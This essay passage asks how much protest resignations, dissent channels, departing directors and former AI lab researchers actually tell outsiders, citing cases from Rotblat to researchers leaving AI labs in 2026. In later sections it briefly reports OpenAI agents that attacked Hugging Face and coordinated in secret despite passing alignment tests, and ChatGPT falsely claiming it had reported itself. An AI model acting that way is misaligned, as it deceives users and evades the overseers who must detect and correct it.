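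This evidence does not show that current employees make better witnesses. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people whose warnings went nowhere, and Beri and Baker did not compare how much listeners believed current and former staff. The complaints also differ from those at an AI lab. Fraud and safety violations were the most common, and an investigator can usually establish whether those happened. A researcher's warning about what next year's model will do is much harder to check.

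### Officials who resign in protest

In 1974, Hirschman was looking forward to a study of high-level resignations in America and Britain, almost certainly Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's *Resignation in Protest*, published the next year. Weisband and Franck distinguished officials who left quietly from protesters, who had criticised the government publicly, clearly and under their own names between six months before resigning and two years after. Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976) gives their main results for the twentieth century.

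| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Of the American officials who resigned in protest, 11.8% returned to government in any post, compared with 35.8% of those who resigned quietly. In Britain, protesters did slightly better than those who kept quiet. Weisband and Franck attributed the difference between the countries mainly to the independent platform that British ministers have in Parliament. A minister who leaves the Cabinet normally keeps his seat, so he can still make speeches there, and his party may want him back in a later government. An American cabinet secretary cannot sit in Congress, so he loses his audience when he resigns his office. Weisband and Franck wanted to amend the US Constitution so that members of Congress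 would fill the Cabinet and keep their seats.

A researcher who resigns from a lab is closer to the position of an American official than a British minister, unless she has a university post or another base outside the lab's control. Her protest may be more convincing because she loses more by making it. More than half of the resigners in Britain went public, so outsiders could learn more from a minister's silence there. They can likewise learn more from a researcher's silence when her lab tolerates criticism.

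Shapiro thought people's motives for resigning varied too much to draw conclusions from these figures. A quiet resigner may have left over a grave moral question or because he was tired of Washington. A protester may have stayed out of government because his old colleagues punished him, because the other party won the next election, or because he no longer wanted a job there. The definition also misclassifies some people. It would count Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793, as a quiet resigner, although he had encouraged James Madison to attack the government's policy in print and later led the opposition party to victory.

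This objection is easily enough to dismiss the British gap, which is only 3.5 percentage points. The American gap is harder to dismiss, even though the numbers behind it must be small. The two percentages for American protesters would fit a group of 34 in which four returned to government, one of them to a post as good as before. If protesters had done as well as quiet resigners, about seven would have regained such a post. Some of the difference may still come from temperament, since people who quarrel in public may struggle to find another job whatever they quarrelled about.

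### What resigning officials told the public

All these figures are about careers. Shapiro accepted that more informed public debate was the one benefit a protest resignation could always bring, but he doubted that resigners were reliable informants. Someone who has just resigned wants to justify himself as well as to explain. In October 1973 Elliot Richardson resigned as US attorney general rather than fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Few people knew that he had spent the previous week helping the White House press Cox into compromises that would have limited Cox's access to President Nixon's tapes.

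Shapiro also noticed that a president often cannot fully answer an official who resigns without revealing secrets, and so attacks the person instead. A lab with trade secrets has the same excuse, and outsiders can't tell whether the excuse is honest.

People who resigned from the British government had a platform, but they did not always use it to reveal what they knew. When Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in 1938, he condemned Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's policy but did not mention the incident that had led him to resign, Chamberlain's rebuff of a secret diplomatic initiative by President Roosevelt. The public could have guessed that Eden disagreed with the policy, but only an insider could have told it about the rebuff.

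In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Hall Hall (2021) describes three resignations over the Iraq war that differ a good deal in how much inside knowledge they conveyed. Hall Hall is a British diplomat who herself resigned in 2019 over what she was required to say about Brexit. Ann Wright, the deputy head of the American mission in Mongolia, resigned in March 2003. One of her main reasons was that the evidence Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had presented to the United Nations did not convince her. That presentation was public, so her objection, like Parnas's criticism of missile defence, needed no inside knowledge.

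Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned the same month. She wrote in her letter that the war would be unlawful without a second Security Council resolution, and that her office had consistently advised this. Only an insider could have reported that advice. But the public did not see the letter until 2005, two years after the invasion, when the BBC obtained it under freedom of information law. Wilmshurst has said little in public since.

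Carne Ross's case is the most like that of a former lab researcher. He was Britain's Iraq expert at the Security Council from 1998 to 2002 and stopped working on Iraq a few months before the war. He could say from his own experience that officials had not regarded Iraq's weapons as a threat to Britain while he was in the job. For the months after he left, he had to ask former colleagues, who told him that no new evidence had changed the assessment. He also admitted to Hall Hall that he had wondered at the time whether there was intelligence he had not seen. In 2004 he secretly put all this in writing for an official inquiry before resigning. When his testimony became public, it added to the calls for a fuller inquiry.

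Although Ross's evidence was no longer recent, it was valuable partly because he separated what he had seen from what colleagues told him later, and because he testified while he was still a diplomat. He waited more than a year after the invasion to do so, which he now calls cowardice. After he resigned, the Foreign Office's security department warned him that it would prosecute him if he spoke publicly about his work.

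Most resignation letters contain much less than this. According to Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. Many explained their decisions in letters or newspaper articles, which Clark found were often written in moral language. The officials wanted to avoid taking part in abuses, to distance themselves from policies and rhetoric they found repugnant, or to admit that staying was futile. If the policy is already public, readers learn little from one such letter beyond its author's opinion, though a hundred of them do show widespread discontent.

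### The State Department's dissent channel

Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to object formally without resigning, by sending a message through the State Department's dissent channel. The channel is open to any American employee of the department or the aid agency USAID. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), senders are promised a review by senior officials, an acknowledgement within two working days, a proper answer within 30 to 60 working days, and protection from punishment.

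Few people use the State Department's dissent channel. The department received just over 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, or about eight a year. The record was 33 in 1977, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), which the diplomats' professional association publishes. Harry Kopp, a former deputy assistant secretary of state whom Hall Hall quotes, thinks only a handful of the messages ever affected policy. The Congressional Research Service reached a similar view from the few messages that are public.

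An accurate, timely message that reaches the right people can still change nothing. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in East Pakistan, and 20 of his staff sent a telegram that urged Washington to act against what they called "selective genocide" there. They also predicted that a new country would emerge, and Bangladesh became independent before the end of the year. But President Nixon needed Pakistan's friendship for his policy towards China, and his administration did not act on the telegram and had Blood moved back to Washington. Its failure to act is poor evidence that it learned nothing from the telegram, because it may have believed every word and cared more about China.

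Eric Rubin, a career diplomat, was treated more gently in 1993 after he and 12 others signed a message about Bosnia. The secretary of state, Warren Christopher, invited them in, listened, and said he had already known and weighed their arguments. If that was true, he learned little from the message except that 13 of his own staff felt strongly enough to sign it. Rubin suffered no penalty, but he told Hall Hall that dissenters can get a reputation among colleagues and then find that nobody offers them the jobs they need to stay in the service.

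Somebody leaked that message to the New York Times. The only dissent message that the Congressional Research Service credits with some influence, a 1992 message also about Bosnia, leaked too. Perhaps outside pressure gave it that influence, or perhaps people only leak messages that were already likely to matter. Kopp thinks leaks defeat the channel's purpose. In 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and it reached the press before it reached its addressees. Kopp argues that a memo signed by a thousand people, or even 50, is sure to get out, and that its audience then becomes the public. More signatures are stronger evidence that the staff are worried, but they also make managers less willing to treat the memo as advice.

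The State Department keeps messages sent through its dissent channel secret, so the public learns from them very slowly. When it released many of the older ones in 2018, they were about three decades old or more. Defenders of the channel, writing in The Foreign Service Journal, say that strong dissents have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later, which is plausible but hard to test. The channel has also been useful for publicity. The Nixon administration set it up after 20 diplomats wrote to condemn the invasion of Cambodia, and promoted it to reporters as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). A lab that opens a similar channel can get the same kind of publicity whether or not its executives read the messages.

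Dissent channels in other parts of the US government have had similar results. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog, looked at six agencies for its report *Stifling Dissent*. Many federal employees called their channels a waste of time and said they feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent had led to change.

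### Staying without keeping access

Officials who object to a policy but stay in their jobs can also lose access to information about it. Hall Hall, head of human rights at the Foreign Office from 2004 to 2006, wrote to the foreign secretary and other senior officials to ask whether Britain was using information that other countries had obtained by torture. The foreign secretary came to see her and was reassuring, but she never got a clear answer. In her last few months in the post, her colleagues left her out of internal discussions on counter-terrorism.

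George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, objected several times to the secret sale of arms to Iran in exchange for hostages, but the commission that later investigated the affair found that he had "distanced" himself from events. In 1986 Shultz had told reporters he would resign if the government made him take a lie-detector test, and the White House quickly dropped the plan, according to a Brown University account of public service ethics. Critics asked why he had threatened to resign over his own honour and not over the arms sales. The public learned nothing about the sales from his staying in office, and by distancing himself he limited what he could have disclosed.

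Matt Waxman had better luck at the US Defense Department, where he advised on the treatment of prisoners in the "War on Terror" from 2004 to 2005. He thought the policy was wrong but decided to stay for a while because officials, Congress and the courts were still arguing about it. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, invited him to make his case. Congress passed minimum standards of treatment in 2005, and in 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that part of the Geneva Conventions applied to the prisoners. So many people were pushing for reform that nobody can say how much Waxman contributed. His reasoning is still useful to a lab researcher, who could ask whether anyone with power over the decision is undecided.

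### Who leaves and who waits

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models mathematically why some officials leave over policy and others don't. The model has a president, a bureaucrat who cares about policy, and two periods with an election in between. Policies are points on a line, with the current policy at zero. Each person has a favourite point and likes a policy less the further it lies from there. In each period, each can work on a proposal and chooses an effort between 0 and 1. That effort is their chance of producing a workable proposal, and it lowers their payoff by its square. The president chooses between the proposals and the current policy, and the bureaucrat must then help carry out the choice or quit.

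Quitting does not stop the policy, because a replacement who cares only about the job will carry it out. But the bureaucrat who quits escapes the distress of doing something she thinks is wrong. In the model, her policy payoff after quitting is zero. If her favourite point is b and the president orders policy x, her payoff from staying this period is |b| − |b − x|, which is how much closer to b the new policy is than the old one. She quits if that payoff is a loss larger than V, the value she expects from still being there next period.

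Suppose the current policy is 0 and a hostile president orders a change to −4. A moderate official whose favourite policy is 3 was 3 units from the old policy and is 7 from the new one, so she loses 4. An extreme official whose favourite is 20 goes from 20 units away to 24 and also loses 4. If a friendly president then wins the election and enacts his own favourite, 8, the extreme official gains 8 compared with the old policy. The moderate would be 5 units away instead of the original 3, so she would lose 2 if she carried out that policy as well. She therefore has much less reason to wait for a friendly president, and she quits.

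In Cameron and de Figueiredo's example, a hostile president who gets the policy he wants drives out every official whose own preference is no more extreme than the friendly president's. Many officials with somewhat more extreme preferences leave too, and the rest stay and wait for him to leave office. More of them stay if the friendly president is likely to win or if the hostile one is less radical.

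Moderates can also leave under a president from their own side. The official at 3 loses 2 when the president orders 8, and she will probably leave. An official at 3.9 loses only 0.2 and may stay, hoping to make a difference, because the president may accept his plan if the president's own staff fail to produce one next time.

After several changes of president, this process leaves an agency with committed extremists and staff who do little beyond keeping their jobs, because the moderates who worked hard on policy have gone. A president who makes policy centrally also gives the people who stay less reason to develop ideas, since he will probably override them. The harm falls mostly on a later president from the other side, who would have wanted the people who left.

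The model is about policy and conscience and does not cover public information. The official who quits tells nobody why, so voters learn nothing from her departure. Lab staff, unlike officials, also have no election to wait for. A chief executive may stay for decades, so a researcher who hopes to outlast him may only be putting off a decision. The model also leaves out pay, though Cameron and de Figueiredo say higher pay would keep more people in place. Lab researchers with shares they cannot yet sell have a strong reason to stay that is unrelated to influence.

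If labs do lose their moderates first, outsiders should be careful about what they infer from the critics who remain. These may be people who want drastic change and expect a chance to get it, while colleagues with milder objections have left and colleagues with none say nothing. A manager who hears only from these critics could easily conclude that all criticism is extreme. But the prediction that moderates leave first needs testing. The research that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite finds that departures rise after a change of party, especially among senior officials and those whose views differ most from the new president's, which does not fit well with a model in which the most extreme opponents wait.

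### Directors who resign

Company boards provide better evidence on whether protesters were right, because outsiders can check what happened to the company afterwards. Outside directors, who sit on the board but don't work for the company, see things the public does not, as lab researchers do. However, they meet the managers only about a dozen times a year and depend on them for most of their information.

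Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared 52 resignations that directors announced in the American financial press between 1990 and 2003 with 52 quiet ones. About half of the directors who resigned publicly claimed to be too busy. The others criticised the managers or pointed to a problem that probably involved a conflict with them, so the study contains only about 26 protest exits.

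The directors who protested were more likely to be finance professionals and to have served on the committees that oversee the accounts or executive pay. The companies they left had falling sales, worsening operating results and weak boards, often with the chief executive as chairman. Accruals, the part of reported profit not yet received in cash, had also risen at these companies, and managers can use them to make poor results look better. This evidence comes from the accounts, so it does not depend on trusting the directors. It suggests that the protesters as a group were in a position to know about real trouble, though it cannot show that each complaint was correct.

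In the six months after a public criticism, the companies' shares did better than the market and more of the companies changed their managers. Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism puts pressure on a weak board. But a company in trouble may replace its managers and see its shares recover from a low point anyway. The directors also had selfish reasons to speak. Those who announced their resignations were eight to ten years younger than those who left quietly and had more of a career to protect, so they may have wanted to avoid blame for problems they had failed to stop.

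Investors take these protests seriously. University of Alabama's *Boardroom Brawls* reports on a study by Agrawal and Chen, which found that share prices fall significantly, on average, when a dispute becomes public and directors leave. The companies are also more likely to be delisted from the stock exchange in the following year. These findings are compatible with the good later returns that Dewally and Peck found, because investors could mark a company down when they learn of trouble and back up when the board deals with it.

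Outsiders learn that a resignation was a protest only if somebody reports it. Since 2004 American companies have had to disclose within four days whether a director left because of a disagreement. Dewally and Peck note that over 42% of the 168 resignations that Agrawal and Chen studied from 1995 to 2006 happened in the last two years. It is more likely that many earlier departures also followed disputes, unknown outside the company, than that disputes became so much more common in 2005. No comparable rule requires a lab to explain why a safety researcher left.

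Even unexplained departures can be informative. *The dark side of outside directors*, a working paper by Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, looked at directors who left unexpectedly. Their companies afterwards had worse share and operating performance, and were more likely to correct their published earnings and to face a class action for securities fraud. A test reported in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, Gocek's (2017) summary of the published version, suggests that the directors saw bad news coming and left before it arrived, rather than that losing a good director caused some of the trouble.

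The study's title criticizes these directors for not staying to fix the problem, but a surprise departure was a useful warning for investors. A departure from a lab would be a weaker warning. A director gives up a fairly small job by leaving a board and risks blame and extra work by staying, whereas a researcher may leave because a rival has offered her several times her salary. Outsiders could not learn much from three departures in a month without knowing how many people usually leave such a team, and why.

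Since late 2004, Chinese stock exchanges have required listed companies to disclose when an independent director dissents. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) found that directors tended to dissent in the 60 days before they or the board chairman left. Much of the apparent dissent from inside therefore came from directors who were about to leave or whose chairman was. They still had access to the company's affairs and had less to lose by annoying the chairman. A lab researcher in her last two months is in much the same position, and a memo she writes then may be the frankest and best informed of her career.

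### Reviews by current and former staff

The closest thing to a direct comparison of stayers and leavers comes from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously and state whether they still work there. *Crowdsourced Employer Reviews and Stock Returns* (Green, Huang, Wen and Zhou, 2019) found that shares of companies whose ratings had improved later did significantly better than shares of companies whose ratings had fallen. Changes in ratings also helped to predict surprises in the next quarter's earnings. The effect on returns was concentrated in reviews by current employees.

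Current staff may predict better because they know what has happened in the past few months. They may also hold less of a grudge, though those hoping for promotion could be too favorable. The link to returns came mostly from ratings of career opportunities and senior management, which people can judge at work without access to secrets.

Share returns are an odd way to test whether a reviewer is right, because a review can help predict them only if it contains something investors don't already know. Suppose a former employee accurately reports that managers ignored complaints two years ago. If that has already hurt the company's results, the share price reflects it and her review won't help predict returns. The finding is therefore good evidence that current staff have more new information, but much weaker evidence that former staff are wrong.

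The reviewers were also anonymous, so current employees could be frank without risking their jobs. A researcher who criticises her lab under her own name does not have that protection. Most of the former employees were not protesters either, since people usually leave ordinary jobs for reasons other than protest. The study is better evidence for asking current lab staff for their views in confidence than for relying on what they will say in public.

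### Rotblat and the Franck Report

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, included a scientist who left for reasons of conscience and a group who stayed and objected. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the work because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he asked to leave. The authorities agreed on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

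Rotblat's departure therefore looked like a quiet exit for personal reasons, and outsiders could learn nothing from it. In his full account, published in 1985, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The remark was as relevant after 40 years as when he left, but by then the claim rested on his memory of a dinner conversation.

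In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report to the secretary of war. They argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning and suggested demonstrating it first in an uninhabited place. They also warned of an arms race, since Soviet scientists knew enough to build their own bomb within a few years however hard the Americans tried to keep theirs secret. Because they still worked on the project, they knew the bomb was nearly ready, and they wrote while the government could still change its plans.

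Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary. A panel of four leading scientists on the project, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised a few days later that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The government used the bomb in August. The report came out, with some cuts, in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Franck group informed the government far better than Rotblat did, and the public some four decades sooner. But this comparison understates what leaving can achieve, because wartime secrecy stopped Rotblat from protesting when he left. A researcher who resigns from a lab today can usually give her reasons the same day, even if her contract keeps her from revealing the details. The Franck group benefited in the long run from having put their argument in writing and dated it. Anyone who read it in 1949 could see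 that they had been right about the Soviet bomb, without relying on the seven men's memories of what they had said.

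## What happened to AI researchers after they left

By December 2026, the researchers best known for warning about AI after leaving a lab had been gone for three months to about three and a half years. Most of their well-known claims depended little on current access to a lab, so losing that access weakened the claims little. The table lists eight of these researchers, starting with the most recent departure.

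| Person | Left | Main claim | Inside knowledge needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are racing to build AI that could kill everyone | Little for the danger, more for how staff talk and work | Vague, with no documents |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Google signed a Pentagon deal before finishing a review of his proposed limits | Yes, of past events | He saw only part of how Google decided |
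| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | The world is in peril, and staff feel pressure to set their values aside | Only for the pressure | Too general to check |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead to manipulation | Little | Concerns harm that OpenAI might still avoid |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | OpenAI should prove its claims about safety | Some, of past practice | He cannot see what OpenAI has since fixed |
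| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI misdescribed its own caution over GPT-2 | Yes, of past events | He was defending work he took part in |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Labs may not notice when their safety work fails | Almost none | Relies on what OpenAI discloses |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | None | Other leading scientists disagree |

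### The first three months

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other outlets counted views, which can include several from the same person. Even so, earlier resignations had much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million in 48 hours for Sharma's letter.

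Coxon was the least senior of the three, and his argument was not obviously new. But the public mood had changed. By then, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Lichtenberg also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence for or against his argument.

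It did draw politicians' attention. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Most of what Coxon wrote did not depend on inside knowledge. The heads of AI companies had already said publicly that AI could end humanity, as he pointed out in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. But he added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. He also said that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

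Only an insider could report those conversations. Three safety researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Their support is stronger evidence than another former employee's would be, because they could still hear the same conversations. But Coxon accused executives of saying one thing in private and another in public without naming any of them, so outsiders can't check that accusation.

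His knowledge of OpenAI was already becoming outdated when he posted. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he had probably left OpenAI by about May, before the Hugging Face attack in July. His claim that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake described the company before the attack, and an accident like that could well change how staff think. He probably knew little more about the attack itself than a careful reader of the published reports.

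According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. This is the most informative thing he said about the company, and it weakens his case. It is believable because a critic with a grudge would be unlikely to volunteer it, although someone who worked on training models for four months could easily have missed a skipped safety test. It also seems inconsistent with his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. He may think racing is irresponsible however carefully a company does it, but readers can judge that argument without relying on what he saw.

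Journalists mostly criticised Coxon for being vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that anyone could shut down. She quotes another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, as saying that Coxon was not revealing non-public information about either company. Coxon largely agrees. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves.

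Documents would have helped with his claims about what executives say in private, but they could not have settled whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Forlini also suggests that his lack of detail may make it easier for colleagues to speak up without feeling that they need proof. More people could then speak, though each would add less.

Some people who want faster AI development suspect a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. According to Gizmodo, he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. That shows he planned the publicity, but not that anyone else planned the resignation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Amodei could instead have pointed out how briefly Coxon had worked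 there, as Facebook did with Frances Haugen.

### Coxon after ten weeks

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares there were due to vest, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether the OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

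His shares are a poor reason to doubt his warning, since the slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value. But they affect how much listeners should infer from his sacrifice, because he gave up one stake and kept another that might be worth a lot of money.

Coxon also told Reich he was not sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. If a lab rehired him, he would regain up-to-date knowledge but probably lose some of his freedom to talk about it.

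On 19 November Coxon joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters and accused the company of planning to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, as early as 2027. He had some direct experience of the work leading up to it, since he told New York's councillors that he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself. But if company plans have a half-life of six months, as guessed earlier, a plan he knew of on his last day had about a 76% chance of still being in place when he spoke, and that chance would fall to 50% by March 2027. He may also have known his own team's plans better than the company's.

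The rest of what he said in the interview didn't require inside access. He said slowing AI down was now a political problem and only political action would work. He plans to join a non-profit, perhaps to do forecasting research, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). In September he had also considered working for an auditing agency. Auditing could give him access to companies' records again, whereas as a forecaster he would mostly depend on what companies publish.

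### The New York hearing

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, four weeks after resigning. The council was considering ten AI bills and had called all 51 members to a hearing for the first time since 2022. Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

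Coxon's most useful testimony was that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. An outsider would struggle to know how carefully the code is checked. If a practice like this has a half-life of eight months, the chance that his account still held four weeks after he left was about 92%. Anthropic could answer him by publishing the share of code changes that a person had read. Coxon could have strengthened his claim by saying which teams he meant, since he had worked only on the early stage of training.

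Turner was less famous than Coxon but gave more specific evidence. He had left Google DeepMind in June after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, he said, did not restrict "killer robots or mass spying". *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner had sent the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Turner said they never finished evaluating the proposal and that Google signed in the meantime.

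This account names people, describes a document and concerns past events, so it will be as useful in five years as it was in October. Google could dispute it by producing Dafoe and Larter's messages or the signed contract. The account is weakest on what happened after Hassabis passed the proposal on, because Turner was not one of the reviewers. They may have stopped because they knew Google would never accept the terms, but that would not make the review look much better.

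The witnesses' estimates of the danger were less informative. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, while Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Hinton has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. These figures measure somewhat different things, but their spread suggests that people who have worked inside a lab do not arrive at the same estimate. Councillors learned from the estimates that several well-informed people are very worried. They would have learned more by asking each witness which of his claims were based on things he had seen himself, and when he had seen them.

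The witnesses who still had access told the council less about what was happening inside the companies. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable, The Indian Express reports. Dwyer added that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. The council can hold OpenAI to that standard, but Dwyer's statement does not show whether the company's newest models meet it. Because Dwyer was representing the company, the council also learned little about what a worried colleague would have said.

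### Sharma's letter and Hitzig's essay

Zoë Hitzig's February 2026 essay gave readers much more to examine than Mrinank Sharma's letter did. Sharma, who had joined Anthropic in 2023, wrote that the danger came from a series of connected crises as well as from AI and bioweapons. He came closest to an accusation when he said that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

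Employees of almost any ambitious company could say the same, so the statement hardly helps a reader tell a reckless lab from a careful one. As head of a safeguards research team, Sharma must have known a good deal about how well Anthropic's protections worked, but he included none of it in his letter, perhaps out of confidentiality or courtesy. He also wrote that he hoped to study poetry and become invisible for a while, so reporters were unlikely to get him to say more.

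Hitzig objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. In her New York Times essay, she argued that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on this record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands well enough to prevent. Readers know what they have typed into ChatGPT, so they can judge most of this argument without trusting her. But outsiders would need internal records to check her fear that OpenAI might already be weakening its own principles to keep people using the product.

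Hitzig's main objection gets easier to check over time, unlike most claims based on inside knowledge. Once advertisements appear, users can see what kind they get, and researchers can test whether the advertisements are based on what people have confided. If OpenAI kept to strict limits for several years, Hitzig would look too pessimistic, but no comparable event could show that Sharma was wrong.

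### Former employees who correct the record

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after about six years, used what he knew from his time there to dispute the company's account of its own history. In a March 2025 document on its approach to safety, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with outsized caution because it then expected very capable AI to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems step by step and learn from their use.

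Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected in public. OpenAI had released the model in stages, starting with smaller versions, and shared what it learned along the way. He said this was entirely consistent with the step-by-step approach the company now presented as a change of mind, and that none of it had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

Brundage's five months away from OpenAI made no difference to his argument about the staged release, because the events were already six years old. Readers also didn't have to rely on his memory. They could compare the later explanation with the one in OpenAI's 2019 report on the release, which he co-wrote. He did have a personal reason to defend the decision, since it was partly his own work.

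Brundage also took the 2025 document to mean that OpenAI would slow down only if there were overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He inferred this from the published text, and he knew no better than other careful readers what OpenAI's leaders had meant. Still, a company can use its version of the past to justify what it does now, and as people leave, fewer of its staff can correct that version. Those who remain may not want to contradict their employer in public. In January 2026 Brundage launched an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. Such audits would give outsiders access to current records, which he lost when he left.

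Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years of safety work. He didn't announce his departure until late January 2025, when he called the race towards artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble.

In an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, drew on old inside knowledge but made a demand that did not depend on it. OpenAI had announced that it had reduced the mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would allow erotica for adults. Adler recalled that in 2021 his team had found a customer's text-based adventure game full of sexual content, after which OpenAI decided not to allow such uses. He did not claim to know that the company was wrong when it said ChatGPT had become safer, but he asked it to publish figures that would let outsiders see whether the mental health problems had declined.

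Adler has also described no longer being sure how his old employer's product works. In 2025 he studied a very long conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions and then claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI. He told Fortune that he knew from his years at the company that ChatGPT could not do this, but its replies were so insistent that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. It had not, so his knowledge was still correct, but he could no longer confirm it as an employee could, by looking at the system or asking the team responsible.

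### From insider to outside expert

Kokotajlo spoke at the New York hearing as an outside analyst, two and a half years after leaving OpenAI. He told the council that AI safety was more like psychology than engineering, because companies train their systems instead of designing them in detail. He thought labs were already poor at noticing when a model had the wrong goals and would soon get much worse at it. A lab might therefore think it had solved the problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later".

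Kokotajlo's main evidence was OpenAI's own disclosure about the Hugging Face attack. He said the agents had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, yet they coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. Anyone could have read this in the company's account. Kokotajlo added an explanation of why it mattered, which listeners can assess without knowing when he last had access to OpenAI's systems.

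The earlier guesses imply about a 7% chance that what Kokotajlo had seen of OpenAI's safeguards was still true, and about a 56% chance for what he had seen of its culture. He made one claim about culture, that AI companies move fast and break things. Coxon told the council the same thing and had left OpenAI about two years after Kokotajlo, which makes the description more likely to be current. Their accounts are not fully independent, though, because Coxon has spoken admiringly of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025.

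*AI 2027* describes, in dated steps, how AI might come to automate AI research and then surpass people. It relied mainly on published trends and reasoning. It brought Kokotajlo a large audience and strengthened his reputation as a forecaster a year after he left OpenAI and lost his inside access. He had begun to build that reputation in 2021, before he joined the company, by publishing a forecast of AI's development up to 2026.

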